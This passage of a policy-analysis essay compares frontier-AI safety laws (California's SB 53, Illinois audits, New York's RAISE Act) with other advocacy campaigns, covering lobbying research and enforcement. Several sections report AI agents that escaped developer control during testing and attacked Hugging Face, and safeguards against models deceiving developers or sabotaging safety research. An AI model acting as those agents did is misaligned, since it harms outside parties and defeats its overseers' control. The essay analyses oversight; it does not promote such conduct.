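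Illinois went further with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which requires an independent auditor to examine each frontier developer's safety practices every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the legislature passed it with broad support. The audits that the sponsors gave up in California were therefore adopted in Illinois less than a year later. This suggests that a concession in the first state need not be permanent, though it doesn't prove that the sponsors could have kept the audits in California in 2025. Illinois has a different governor, its legislators could point to two existing laws, and few AI companies have their headquarters there.

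The audits may also help California. A developer is unlikely to run separate safety programmes for Illinois and California, so an auditor working under the Illinois law will examine much the same practices that SB 53 covers. The benefit will depend on how much of each audit the public or other states can read.

As with LEEP, advocates carried a similar request from one government to the next. But while a lead limit in Malawi doesn't protect children in Niger, the first state to regulate frontier AI companies affects their behaviour everywhere, because a handful of them train nearly all frontier models. The second and third laws therefore add less than the first unless they require something new. The Illinois audits are new, and New York's deadline is too, to a lesser degree.

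### Who deserves the credit

Encode says that it "formally sponsored and helped pass" SB 53 and helped pass the other two laws. The California legislature's records confirm the sponsorship. For New York and Illinois, the evidence is Encode's own account, including that its staff stood beside Governor Pritzker at the Illinois signing. Governors invite friends and allies to such ceremonies, so the staff's presence is evidence that Encode was involved, but not of how much difference it made.

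Several others had strong reasons to want a law like SB 53. Wiener had spent a year on SB 1047 and would very likely have introduced another bill whoever sponsored it. Newsom had promised in his veto message that California would not abandon its responsibility, and his own experts then recommended the main provisions. Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor, particularly wanted the public computing cluster, which gave people with no interest in catastrophic risk a reason to support the bill.

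The AI companies also made SB 53 easier to pass. Anthropic supported the bill, and according to Encode AI, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made voluntary commitments of the kind that SB 53 turned into law. As with the paint manufacturers in Malawi, companies accept a rule more easily when it also covers all their competitors. But the AI companies mainly had to keep commitments they had already made, and whose terms they could write themselves, while the paint manufacturers had to change their product.

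Without Encode or Secure AI Project, then, California would probably still have passed some transparency law for frontier developers, perhaps in the same year. The sponsors could have influenced the details considerably. They may have saved provisions that Wiener would otherwise have traded away, but the negotiations were private, so outsiders can't check.

Encode may have made more difference in Washington. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked SB 53 before it became law. Encode organised five open letters in six weeks, signed in total by over 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. No single group can claim to have decided a vote with that margin. However, the margin was so large because many senators changed sides together once the moratorium looked likely to lose, and a broad coalition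 can make a proposal look that way. If Encode's letters raised the chance of defeating the moratorium by even a few percentage points, that could matter more than its work on any one state's bill.

Encode also claims smaller federal successes, including a provision in the 2025 defence act stating that only a human may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Center for AI Policy closed before it learned whether its own proposals for such bills had succeeded. Encode pursued many requests at once in several legislatures and did not depend on any one of them to justify itself to donors.

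### Filings and incident reports

The duty to publish is the easiest to check, and companies have published documents. In May 2026 OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was meant to satisfy both California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on incidents, security and outside experts. OpenAI said that an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis for managing the most serious risks, but having two frameworks soon caused trouble.

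The public knows much less about incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, which the law exempts from public records requests. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature an annual summary, but only with anonymous, combined figures. LEEP could buy a can of paint in any shop and have it tested, but an outside group can't use these summaries to find out whether a particular developer reported an incident.

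The state itself seems to have lacked information. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company late that month. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed. If 80 such incidents can occur without the attorney general's office having a full list, the reporting duty misses much of what a regulator would want to know. Most of the incidents probably fell outside the enacted definition, so not disclosing them may have been legal.

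Enforcement requires staff as well as legal powers. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". His office appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That is not unusually slow. Malawi's regulator sent its first warning letters at least three years after promising to act, even though it had only a few paint companies to deal with.

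### Checking a company against its own framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, compares what AI companies have promised with what they do. In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, it made the first public accusation of a violation, saying OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive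 way to measure that ability. Encode's Nathan Calvin, who had read the documents, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The second accusation was that OpenAI had left required risk tiers out of its model reports. OpenAI's new framework says the company will place each model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The accompanying reports should have given twelve tiers in total but gave none, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had instead assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older framework. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control,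 a danger that the attack on Hugging Face had just drawn attention to. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

Like a paint study, this kind of comparison is cheap and requires nobody's permission. It identifies a company and a product, which gives a regulator something specific to act on. When the promise is concrete, as with the missing tiers, anyone can repeat the check in an afternoon and get the same answer.

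It stops working when the promise depends on judgement. A laboratory can find 17,000 ppm of lead in a tin of yellow paint without any dispute over what counts as lead. In the February dispute, the two sides disagreed first about what the framework required and then about what the model could do, and only OpenAI staff had run the relevant tests. A watchdog that relies on a company's published reports can't test the model itself.

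An AI developer can also rewrite its own framework, provided it publishes the new version with a reason, whereas Malawi's manufacturers cannot change the 90 ppm limit. Suppose one company promises to test every model for ten dangers and tests for nine, while another promises three and tests for all three. Only the first has broken the law, although it tested for three times as many dangers. Lawyers who notice this will advise their clients to promise less. If many companies take that advice, compliance rates will rise as the frameworks get weaker.

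Even perfect compliance would be little evidence of reduced harm. If OpenAI had published twelve risk tiers, the public would have learned what it believed about its models, and the company might have had to think harder about loss of control. But the tiers would not have shown that the models were safe, and no body of research comparable to the medical evidence on lead shows that safety frameworks prevent catastrophes.

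The main attraction of the Illinois law is that an auditor with access to internal test results could settle some disputes that a watchdog can't. Such an auditor could have checked how OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Audits and watchdogs work best together, because a watchdog can publish its findings within days, while an annual audit may arrive after the company has replaced the model.

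### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case rests on laws much older and more general than SB 53, the state's new AI safety law. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The opening allegations, which do not mention SB 53, are that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and misled the public about this.

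SB 53 could still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. But the case does not depend on SB 53, and the state could presumably have brought much the same case without it.

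The older laws have practical advantages over SB 53. They let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices he objects to and give up any profits from them. Such an order is a bigger threat than the fines, which are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, although the court might count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. SB 53 would also have given OpenAI's lawyers more grounds for a defense, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and defines an incident narrowly.

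OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together, so they evidently agreed that the problem extended beyond OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same general law as the state's case. Private groups had to use a law other than SB 53 because only the attorney general can enforce it.

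The suit is a reminder for founders to check what existing law allows before asking for a new law, as LEEP's founders learned in Malawi.

### Too weak or too burdensome

Some critics think SB 53 barely regulates anything. Johnston, whose organisation depends on the law for its complaints, called its requirements a very low floor because companies must adopt a safety plan and avoid lying about it, but can choose the plan and change it when they need to. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. The committee's analysts called its approach "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standard for what a company must disclose.

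Business groups made the opposite complaint. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless it was amended. Critics of AI safety laws argue that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify regulation, and that early rules could hold back useful research. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, and warned against rules that would drive start-ups out of the state.

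The worry about start-ups is a weak objection to the final law because of the $500 million revenue threshold. It would have been a better objection to some versions of SB 1047. The worry about duplication is stronger, and it grows with each state that passes a law. A developer now has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, under definitions that may not match, and needs an auditor in Illinois. A company with thousands of engineers can manage this, but the effort goes into paperwork rather than safety. The scheme OpenAI wanted would have reduced the paperwork, but it would also have let a company escape state enforcement by signing a voluntary agreement.

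Events in 2026 favoured the first group of critics. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't prevent the attack or, as far as anyone can tell, bring it to light. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the intrusion days after it began. One incident in the law's seventh month isn't a fair test, since requiring companies to describe their precautions may improve those precautions over several years. But stricter duties on internal testing, which SB 1047 came closer to imposing, at least addressed the right activity.

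OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It may have been sincere, or it may have hoped to influence amendments it expected anyway. Either way, the sponsors were better off than they would have been without a law, because restoring the audits or widening the definition of an incident now takes an amendment to an existing statute, and a state office already exists to receive the reports.

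This is the best argument for accepting a weak bill. Green-Lowe, at the Center for AI Policy, had preferred to keep a strong proposal ready for a crisis. The sponsors of SB 53 instead passed what they could and kept the stronger provisions for later. Only their approach produced a law, though Green-Lowe was working in Congress, where hardly anything passes. The risk in the sponsors' approach is that legislators who have passed one AI safety law will feel they have dealt with the subject. Illinois is some evidence against this, but California will be the better test, because its legislators have already passed one such law.

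### The threat from Congress

*Preemption* means that a national law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. It is the largest threat to what Encode and Secure AI Project have won, because a single act of Congress could undo three campaigns. The threat remains even though the ten-year moratorium was defeated in 2025. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

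Later proposals have offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

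The two drafts would leave the sponsors with very different results. The House draft's main duty resembles SB 53's, so California would lose its law but companies would keep publishing much the same information. Illinois would probably lose its audits if a court decided that they target model development, and no state could try anything stronger until the three years were up. The Senate version would give the federal government a power that no state has. Someone who wanted SB 1047 in 2024 might gladly exchange all three state laws for that power, provided it was used.

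State laws may also be why Congress is discussing federal duties. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Companies that face three sets of state rules have a reason to want a single national one. They would struggle to persuade Congress to override the state rules without setting federal ones, because the Senate rejected that idea by 99 votes to 1. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a comprehensive federal bill, but Congress had not passed it, and all three state laws still stood.

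## How the cases compare, and how AI politics differs

Only two of the nine campaigns in this table, LEEP's paint campaign and the AI campaign by Encode and Secure AI Project, ended in binding rules that the advocates can plausibly claim to have shaped.

| Campaign | Ask | Decision-maker | Organised opponents | Cost of complying | How to measure the result | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
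| LEEP | Limit lead in paint to 90 ppm and enforce the limit | Regulators and ministries | None in Malawi; larger manufacturers in a few countries | Low: other pigments and driers | Laboratory tests of paint | Lead paint's market share more than halved in three countries |
| Good Policies | Raise tobacco taxes in Mongolia and Armenia | Finance ministries and parliaments | Tobacco companies | High: lost sales | Tax rates and sales | Talks with parties and officials |
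| Policy Entrepreneurship Network | Keep Ukraine's yearly tobacco tax rises | Parliament | Tobacco companies | High: lost sales | Tax rates and sales | A website for local campaigners |
| Concentric Policies | Raise and collect health taxes in Liberia and Guinea-Bissau | Finance ministries and parliaments | Tobacco and alcohol companies | High: lost sales | Tax rates and revenue | Agreements with two health ministries; Liberia later raised taxes, with unclear credit |
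| Center for Alcohol Policy Solutions | Raise alcohol taxes in Sri Lanka | Finance ministry | Alcohol companies | High: lost sales | Tax rates and sales | Two rises of 20%, probably because of the budget deficit |
| Center for Effective Aid Policy | Several, including more aid for the poorest countries | Parties and aid ministries | Rival claimants for the same money | Other recipients lose funding | Shares of the aid budget | Promises in two Dutch manifestos |
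| ControlAI | Sign a statement, later ban superintelligence | British government and Parliament | AI companies | Very high: companies give up their most ambitious product | Signatures, speeches and bills | A backbench bill |
| Center for AI Policy | License the most advanced AI models | US Congress | Technology companies | High: audits, and perhaps no release | Changes to bills | Edits to three bills that died |
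| Encode and Secure AI Project | Make large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents | State legislatures and governors | Business groups and some AI companies | Low for companies of that size | Published documents | Laws in three states |

### What the successful campaigns had in common

In both successful campaigns, somebody in government wanted the rule or quickly came to want it. Malawi's regulator changed its mind when it saw the test results, and Scott Wiener, the California senator, had already carried one AI safety bill. Both rules cost companies little compared with their revenue. Officials also had specific content they could adopt, namely the 90 ppm limit in Malawi and the recommendations of the governor's own experts in California.

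A campaign can get its rule adopted without some of these advantages. Sri Lanka and Liberia raised taxes that reduced companies' sales, probably because both governments needed the revenue. A modest request can also fail. The Center for AI Policy endorsed a fairly uncontroversial bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and Congress had not passed it when the organisation ran out of money. Organised opposition doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. Business groups fought SB 53 and lost. No industry campaigned against the Center for Effective Aid Policy, but its proposals got only as far as inclusion in two manifestos.

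These nine campaigns are not a random sample. LEEP and the sponsors of SB 53 get attention because they succeeded, and the two organisations that failed most visibly had leaders who wrote about it candidly, which is rare. If twenty charities each had a 10% chance of success and differed only in luck, the chance of at least one success would be 88%, and the founders of that charity would have a convincing story about their method. Luck is a poor explanation for LEEP's whole record, because seven countries adopted rules with its support. But all seven rules were about paint, so they are much better evidence for lead paint campaigns than for small policy charities in general.

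### How often lobbying changes policy

The best protection against this problem is a random sample of issues. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues were the first to collect one, for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew organisations from US federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the busiest, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years.

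After two years, the government had changed policy on 30 of the 98 issues (31%). After four years, it had changed policy on 40 (41%), modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. Neither percentage is a good estimate of a charity's chance of success, because each issue had an average of 23 major advocates, about 40% of them government officials.

The figures do show that two years of lobbying can prove little. On 62 of the issues, lobbying began before the two-year period in which the researchers did their interviews and continued after it. Failing to pass a law in two years, as the Center for AI Policy did, is therefore normal even for lobbyists with far more money.

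Baumgartner and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of success was defending the policy already in place. LEEP had some of this advantage in Malawi, where it asked a regulator to apply an existing standard. Encode and Secure AI Project did not have it in 2025, but they have it now because three states have frontier AI laws, and anyone who wants to remove them has to get a bill through Congress or win in court.

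The president mattered more than any lobby. Advocates of change had an estimated 24% chance of getting some change within two years when the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance when it was. Policy changed significantly in that time on only one of the 18 issues where the administration defended it, and on seven of the 12 where the administration pushed for change. The study covers only the American federal government, but ControlAI has met the same obstacle in Britain, where its proposals have stopped each time they needed the government's agreement.

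### How much money matters

Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource they counted. In their summary of the book, they attribute less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts to resources.

Money predicted so little partly because rich and poor groups often want the same thing. Telephone companies, for example, paid for an entire campaign against a tax on phone calls and recruited consumer groups to make it look more sympathetic. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, a follow-up on the same 98 issues, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues say these mixed coalitions are a large part of the reason. Another reason is that each side brings in more allies when it sees the other doing so.

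Only 19 of the 98 issues had one side with a large advantage in resources. The richer side won six of the seven issues where it defended existing policy and five of the twelve where it sought change. The samples are tiny, but an AI charity should worry most about the first situation, because it may have to challenge existing policy against a much richer opponent.

Later writers have qualified the finding without overturning it. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares it with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a few top interest groups affect which policies governments adopt. Both results can hold, because a few established groups can be influential even if total spending on each side cancels out. A review published by the Cato Institute highlights another of the book's findings, that money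 at least gets a cause into the policy debate. Some causes never get that far because nobody pays a lobbyist to raise them.

Members of the original team later argued on the politics site Good Authority that knowing when business wins matters at least as much as knowing how often. In the original study, business beat labour unions on nine of the eleven issues where they were opposed. Against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations, it won only nine of sixteen. One of the smallest groups in the study, the AIDS campaigners ACT UP, had no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. It was one of many citizen groups that wanted African countries to be able to license cheap copies of patented AIDS drugs. Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order, and his sympathy helped these groups more than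 a large budget would have.

The interviews took place before super PACs existed. These committees can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and AI companies and their investors now use them heavily.

### Agreement on the harm

LEEP never had to persuade anyone that lead is poisonous. Officials in Malawi doubted only that local paint contained it, and one small study convinced them that it did.

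Many people worry about AI, but for different reasons. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which over 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about AI's growth. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* lists worries about lost jobs, electricity prices, water use, children learning less, loneliness and threats to human existence. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A legislator can satisfy those voters by blocking a data centre without doing anything about how companies test their models.

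This spread of concerns can still help an advocate build the kind of mixed coalition that did well against business in the 1999–2002 study. SB 53, for example, gained supporters who cared mainly about its public computing cluster. But each partner wants something in return, and a bill that covers jobs, children and catastrophe is harder to keep specific.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the closest AI equivalent of a local paint study, because it is a documented event involving a named company. It showed that developers can lose control of agents during a test, but it did not settle how likely a catastrophe is, which is what experts disagree about most.

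### What companies have to give up

A manufacturer that stops using lead can still sell yellow paint. What an AI developer would give up depends on the law. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time and lets the developer keep its product, but a ban on superintelligence would force it to abandon its most ambitious product, with no safer version to sell instead. As one would expect, companies have mostly tolerated proposals of the first kind and fought those of the second.

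AI companies have plenty of money for lobbying. According to POGO, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), though it also lobbies on much besides AI. By comparison, the Center for AI Policy's final budget was $400,000 a quarter.

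Not all of this money is spent opposing regulation. Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Between those quarters, it supported SB 53. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported a comprehensive federal bill. A company may want such a law because it worries about safety, because the law would also bind its competitors, or because the law would replace state laws. The bill's wording usually shows which reason matters most. A company mainly concerned with safety should still support the bill without the clause that overrides state laws.

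Election money is divided in the same way. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with around $100 million, favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna. Public First, a rival network that started a few months later with substantial backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

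Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, enough to run the Center for AI Policy for five years, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Despite his side's larger spending, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

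The networks were more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The industry's largest bet on a close race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed after the Democrat nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

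These defeats are better evidence about the two parties than about AI money. Most Republicans whom either network backed lost, including some whom Public First supported, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. The results also don't show whether the spending frightened anyone. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent on defeating Bores might, for example, decide not to sponsor an AI bill. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described punishing people who write state rules as one of the spending's aims.

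In Britain, companies have concentrated on ministers. In their comparison of ControlAI with other campaigns, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. The contrast exaggerates how badly ControlAI did, because it mostly approached backbenchers. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. The volume is credible, because Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) also found a steep rise, from 42 contacts in 2022. That count includes Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament.

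The British government became more willing to regulate despite all these meetings. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). By October, ministers were preparing new safety measures and warning that Britain could not rely on technology giants to police themselves, according to Koopman (2026).

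### A legal text to copy

LEEP could offer every government a recommended limit and a model law. When the Center for AI Policy began drafting in 2023, it had no American law on frontier AI to copy. Founders can now draw on three state laws, and a legislator in a fourth state can combine California's reporting duties with Illinois's audit provisions.

Today there are plenty of draft AI bills but too little agreement on them. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, by a count that POGO cites. AI laws also become outdated faster than limits on lead. A limit of 90 parts per million will mean the same thing in twenty years, but a definition of the most capable AI models may be out of date in two.

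A law still needs defending after it is adopted. The European Commission has proposed loosening the EU's AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) traces the proposals article by article to requests from industry. The matching wording suggests industry influence, but officials may have already agreed with the companies, or may have been responding to pressure from the American government, which Kroet (2025) also describes in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. The companies can afford to keep lobbying. The largest technology firms and associations declare €73 million a year for EU lobbying on all subjects, more than any other sector, according to LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026).

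### How many governments there are to ask

LEEP works in 40 countries. If ten of them each had an independent 30% chance of adopting a rule, LEEP could expect three rules and would have a 97% chance of at least one. A campaign with the same 30% chance in a single parliament would have a 70% chance of getting no rule adopted, even if its staff were just as good.

Working in many countries also lets an organisation learn by comparing approaches. LEEP can try a different approach in its next country and compare the results. ControlAI cannot make this comparison because it gave every British lawmaker the same text.

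Few governments can regulate frontier AI directly, because few companies build it and most of those are American. US states have been the nearest equivalent to LEEP's list of countries, but Congress could bar them all from regulating AI with one law. AI companies can also concentrate their lobbyists in Washington, Brussels and London, whereas no paint manufacturer could send a team to every capital where LEEP works.

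On the other hand, a single AI law can change how a developer behaves everywhere, so an AI campaign is more of a gamble than a paint campaign, though not necessarily worse on average.

### Putting a value on a campaign

For any policy campaign, the benefit per dollar is

**value = (Δp × H × T) / C**

where Δp is the change in the chance of getting the rule, H is the harm the rule would prevent each year, T is the number of years by which the campaign brings the rule forward, and C is the cost. In LEEP's model for Malawi, which follows much the same logic, the most disputed input changed the result about sevenfold.

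For an AI law, H is the product of three guesses: the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the damage it would do, and the fraction of the risk that the law removes. The following numbers are invented. A $3 million campaign raises the chance of a law by two percentage points and would bring it forward by three years. A catastrophe would cause the loss of a billion DALYs, roughly equivalent to 30 million people dying with 33 years of healthy life ahead of each of them. The law removes 1% of the risk. Only the yearly chance of a catastrophe changes from row to row.

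| Yearly chance of catastrophe (invented) | Harm prevented per year, in DALYs | Expected DALYs averted by the campaign | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | $50 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 6,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 600 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 6 | $500,000 |

The cost per DALY varies by a factor of 10,000, although the campaign is the same. LEEP calculates that giving cash to poor households costs $746 per DALY-equivalent. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 would prefer this campaign to cash, but at 1 in 1,000 they would prefer cash. Better reporting by the charity would not settle disagreement about that chance.

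The other inputs are uncertain too, but there is some evidence on Δp. In the study of 98 issues, a side that wanted change had a 17% chance of getting it within two years if its resources relative to its opponents were near the bottom of the range, and 32% if they were near the top. A new nonprofit supplies only a small part of its side's resources, so it should expect to add much less than this 15-point difference, and a founder who claims to raise the chance of a federal law by ten points needs an unusually good explanation. T could be very short if Congress overrides a state law a year after it passes. The fraction of risk removed could be zero, or negative if companies respond to a law by promising less.

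The formula is more useful for choosing between two AI campaigns, because the chance and size of a catastrophe cancel out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one campaign adds ten percentage points to the chance of a transparency law that removes 0.2% of the risk. Another, at the same cost and over the same period, adds 0.2 points to the chance of a licensing law that removes 5%. The first is worth twice as much as the second. If licensing removed 20% of the risk, the second would be worth twice as much as the first. People who disagree completely about the danger of AI can still usefully debate these inputs.

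### Whether a poor campaign harms later ones

A campaign can do harm as well as fail. It may provoke opponents who had not been paying attention, offend a committee chair whose support a better campaign will need, or associate the cause with a badly drafted bill. If a campaign adds two percentage points to the chance of a modest law but takes half a point off the chance of a later law worth ten times as much, its expected harm is two and a half times its expected benefit.

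There is some evidence that opponents react this way. Baumgartner and colleagues think that people often defend existing policy only when a challenge to it starts to look likely to succeed. Leading the Future appeared two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and its first major target was one of the bill's authors. The timing does not prove that the bill prompted the group's creation, since the industry had other reasons to organise before a national election. Advocates can also work against each other. On 22 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, groups that wanted change were competing for different changes, and offices in Congress and Parliament now hear from AI advocates who want transparency, licences or a ban.

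But failure in politics is rarely final. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group whose recommendations became SB 53. Of the 98 issues, ten more had seen some change after four years than after two. Staying silent also has a downside when company lobbyists are already meeting ministers several times a week.

The reply is convincing when a bill fails, but much less so when an advocate damages a relationship. A legislator can vote against a bill and support a better one next year, but an official who catches an advocate exaggerating has little reason to take another meeting. LEEP could recover from such a mistake by shifting its work to another country. An AI charity has no comparable alternative if it loses the trust of the main congressional committees, so it has more reason to check its claims, ask other groups what they have already requested, and test a proposal on a few friendly offices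 before announcing it. García Martínez advises using the same arguments with every party, partly because lawmakers notice when an advocate's message changes with the audience.

### Whether narrow asks win only minor rules

Critics of narrow requests can point to SB 53, which lost its audits and most of its maximum penalty before becoming law. Research on lobbying partly supports them. Of the 40 issues on which policy had changed after four years, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13. On some issues, such as permanent trade relations with China, hardly anyone considered a compromise. An advocate who weakens a proposal to make it acceptable may therefore gain less than expected.

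But many of the 98 issues were obscure, and a significant change to one of them could still be a narrow request. A narrow request can also be strong. A 90 ppm limit covers one substance in one product, but it rules out practically all deliberate use of lead. ControlAI's original statement, which called for "binding regulation" of the most powerful systems, covered far more but didn't oblige the government to do anything specific.

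García Martínez suggests that advocates decide in advance which parts of a proposal are essential and which they can give up. Someone who wants a price on carbon, for example, may accept either a tax or a trading scheme. Similarly, an AI advocate might accept either a state inspector or a private auditor, but insist that somebody outside the company see the test results. By that standard, the final version of SB 53 dropped an essential requirement, which the Illinois law later included.

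The more serious danger is that a minor rule becomes the most that anyone can get. The House draft of June 2026 combined duties like those in SB 53 with a three-year block on state rules. Under that draft, advocates who had won only a transparency law would have helped set the upper limit on regulation nationwide. But without any state laws, there might have been no proposal for national duties. A narrow request is a good first step if it includes the part that matters most and leaves other governments free to go further. Sponsors can write the most important part into the bill, but whether states remain free to go further depends on Congress.

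## Founders, funding and legal form

Newcomers can learn a narrow subject, such as one substance or one clause of a law, in a few months. Charity Entrepreneurship relies on this when it recruits generalists. In *Non-profit Entrepreneur*, an advertisement for its programme, it requires no particular skills or experience, but wants people who adapt to evidence, have a record of outstanding results and aspire to lead. It adds that some of the world's most successful business founders had no prior experience. This is weak support because it leaves out the inexperienced founders whose companies failed.

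### When missing expertise mattered

| Organisation | What the founders had done before | Where they lacked expertise |
|---|---|---|
| LEEP | Medicine (Coulter) | Paint chemistry, so LEEP hired a technologist |
| Center for Effective Aid Policy (CEAP) | No work in development | Knowing which requests a ministry could carry out |
| ControlAI | Technology policy (Miotti) | Contacts in Parliament, which cold emails largely replaced |
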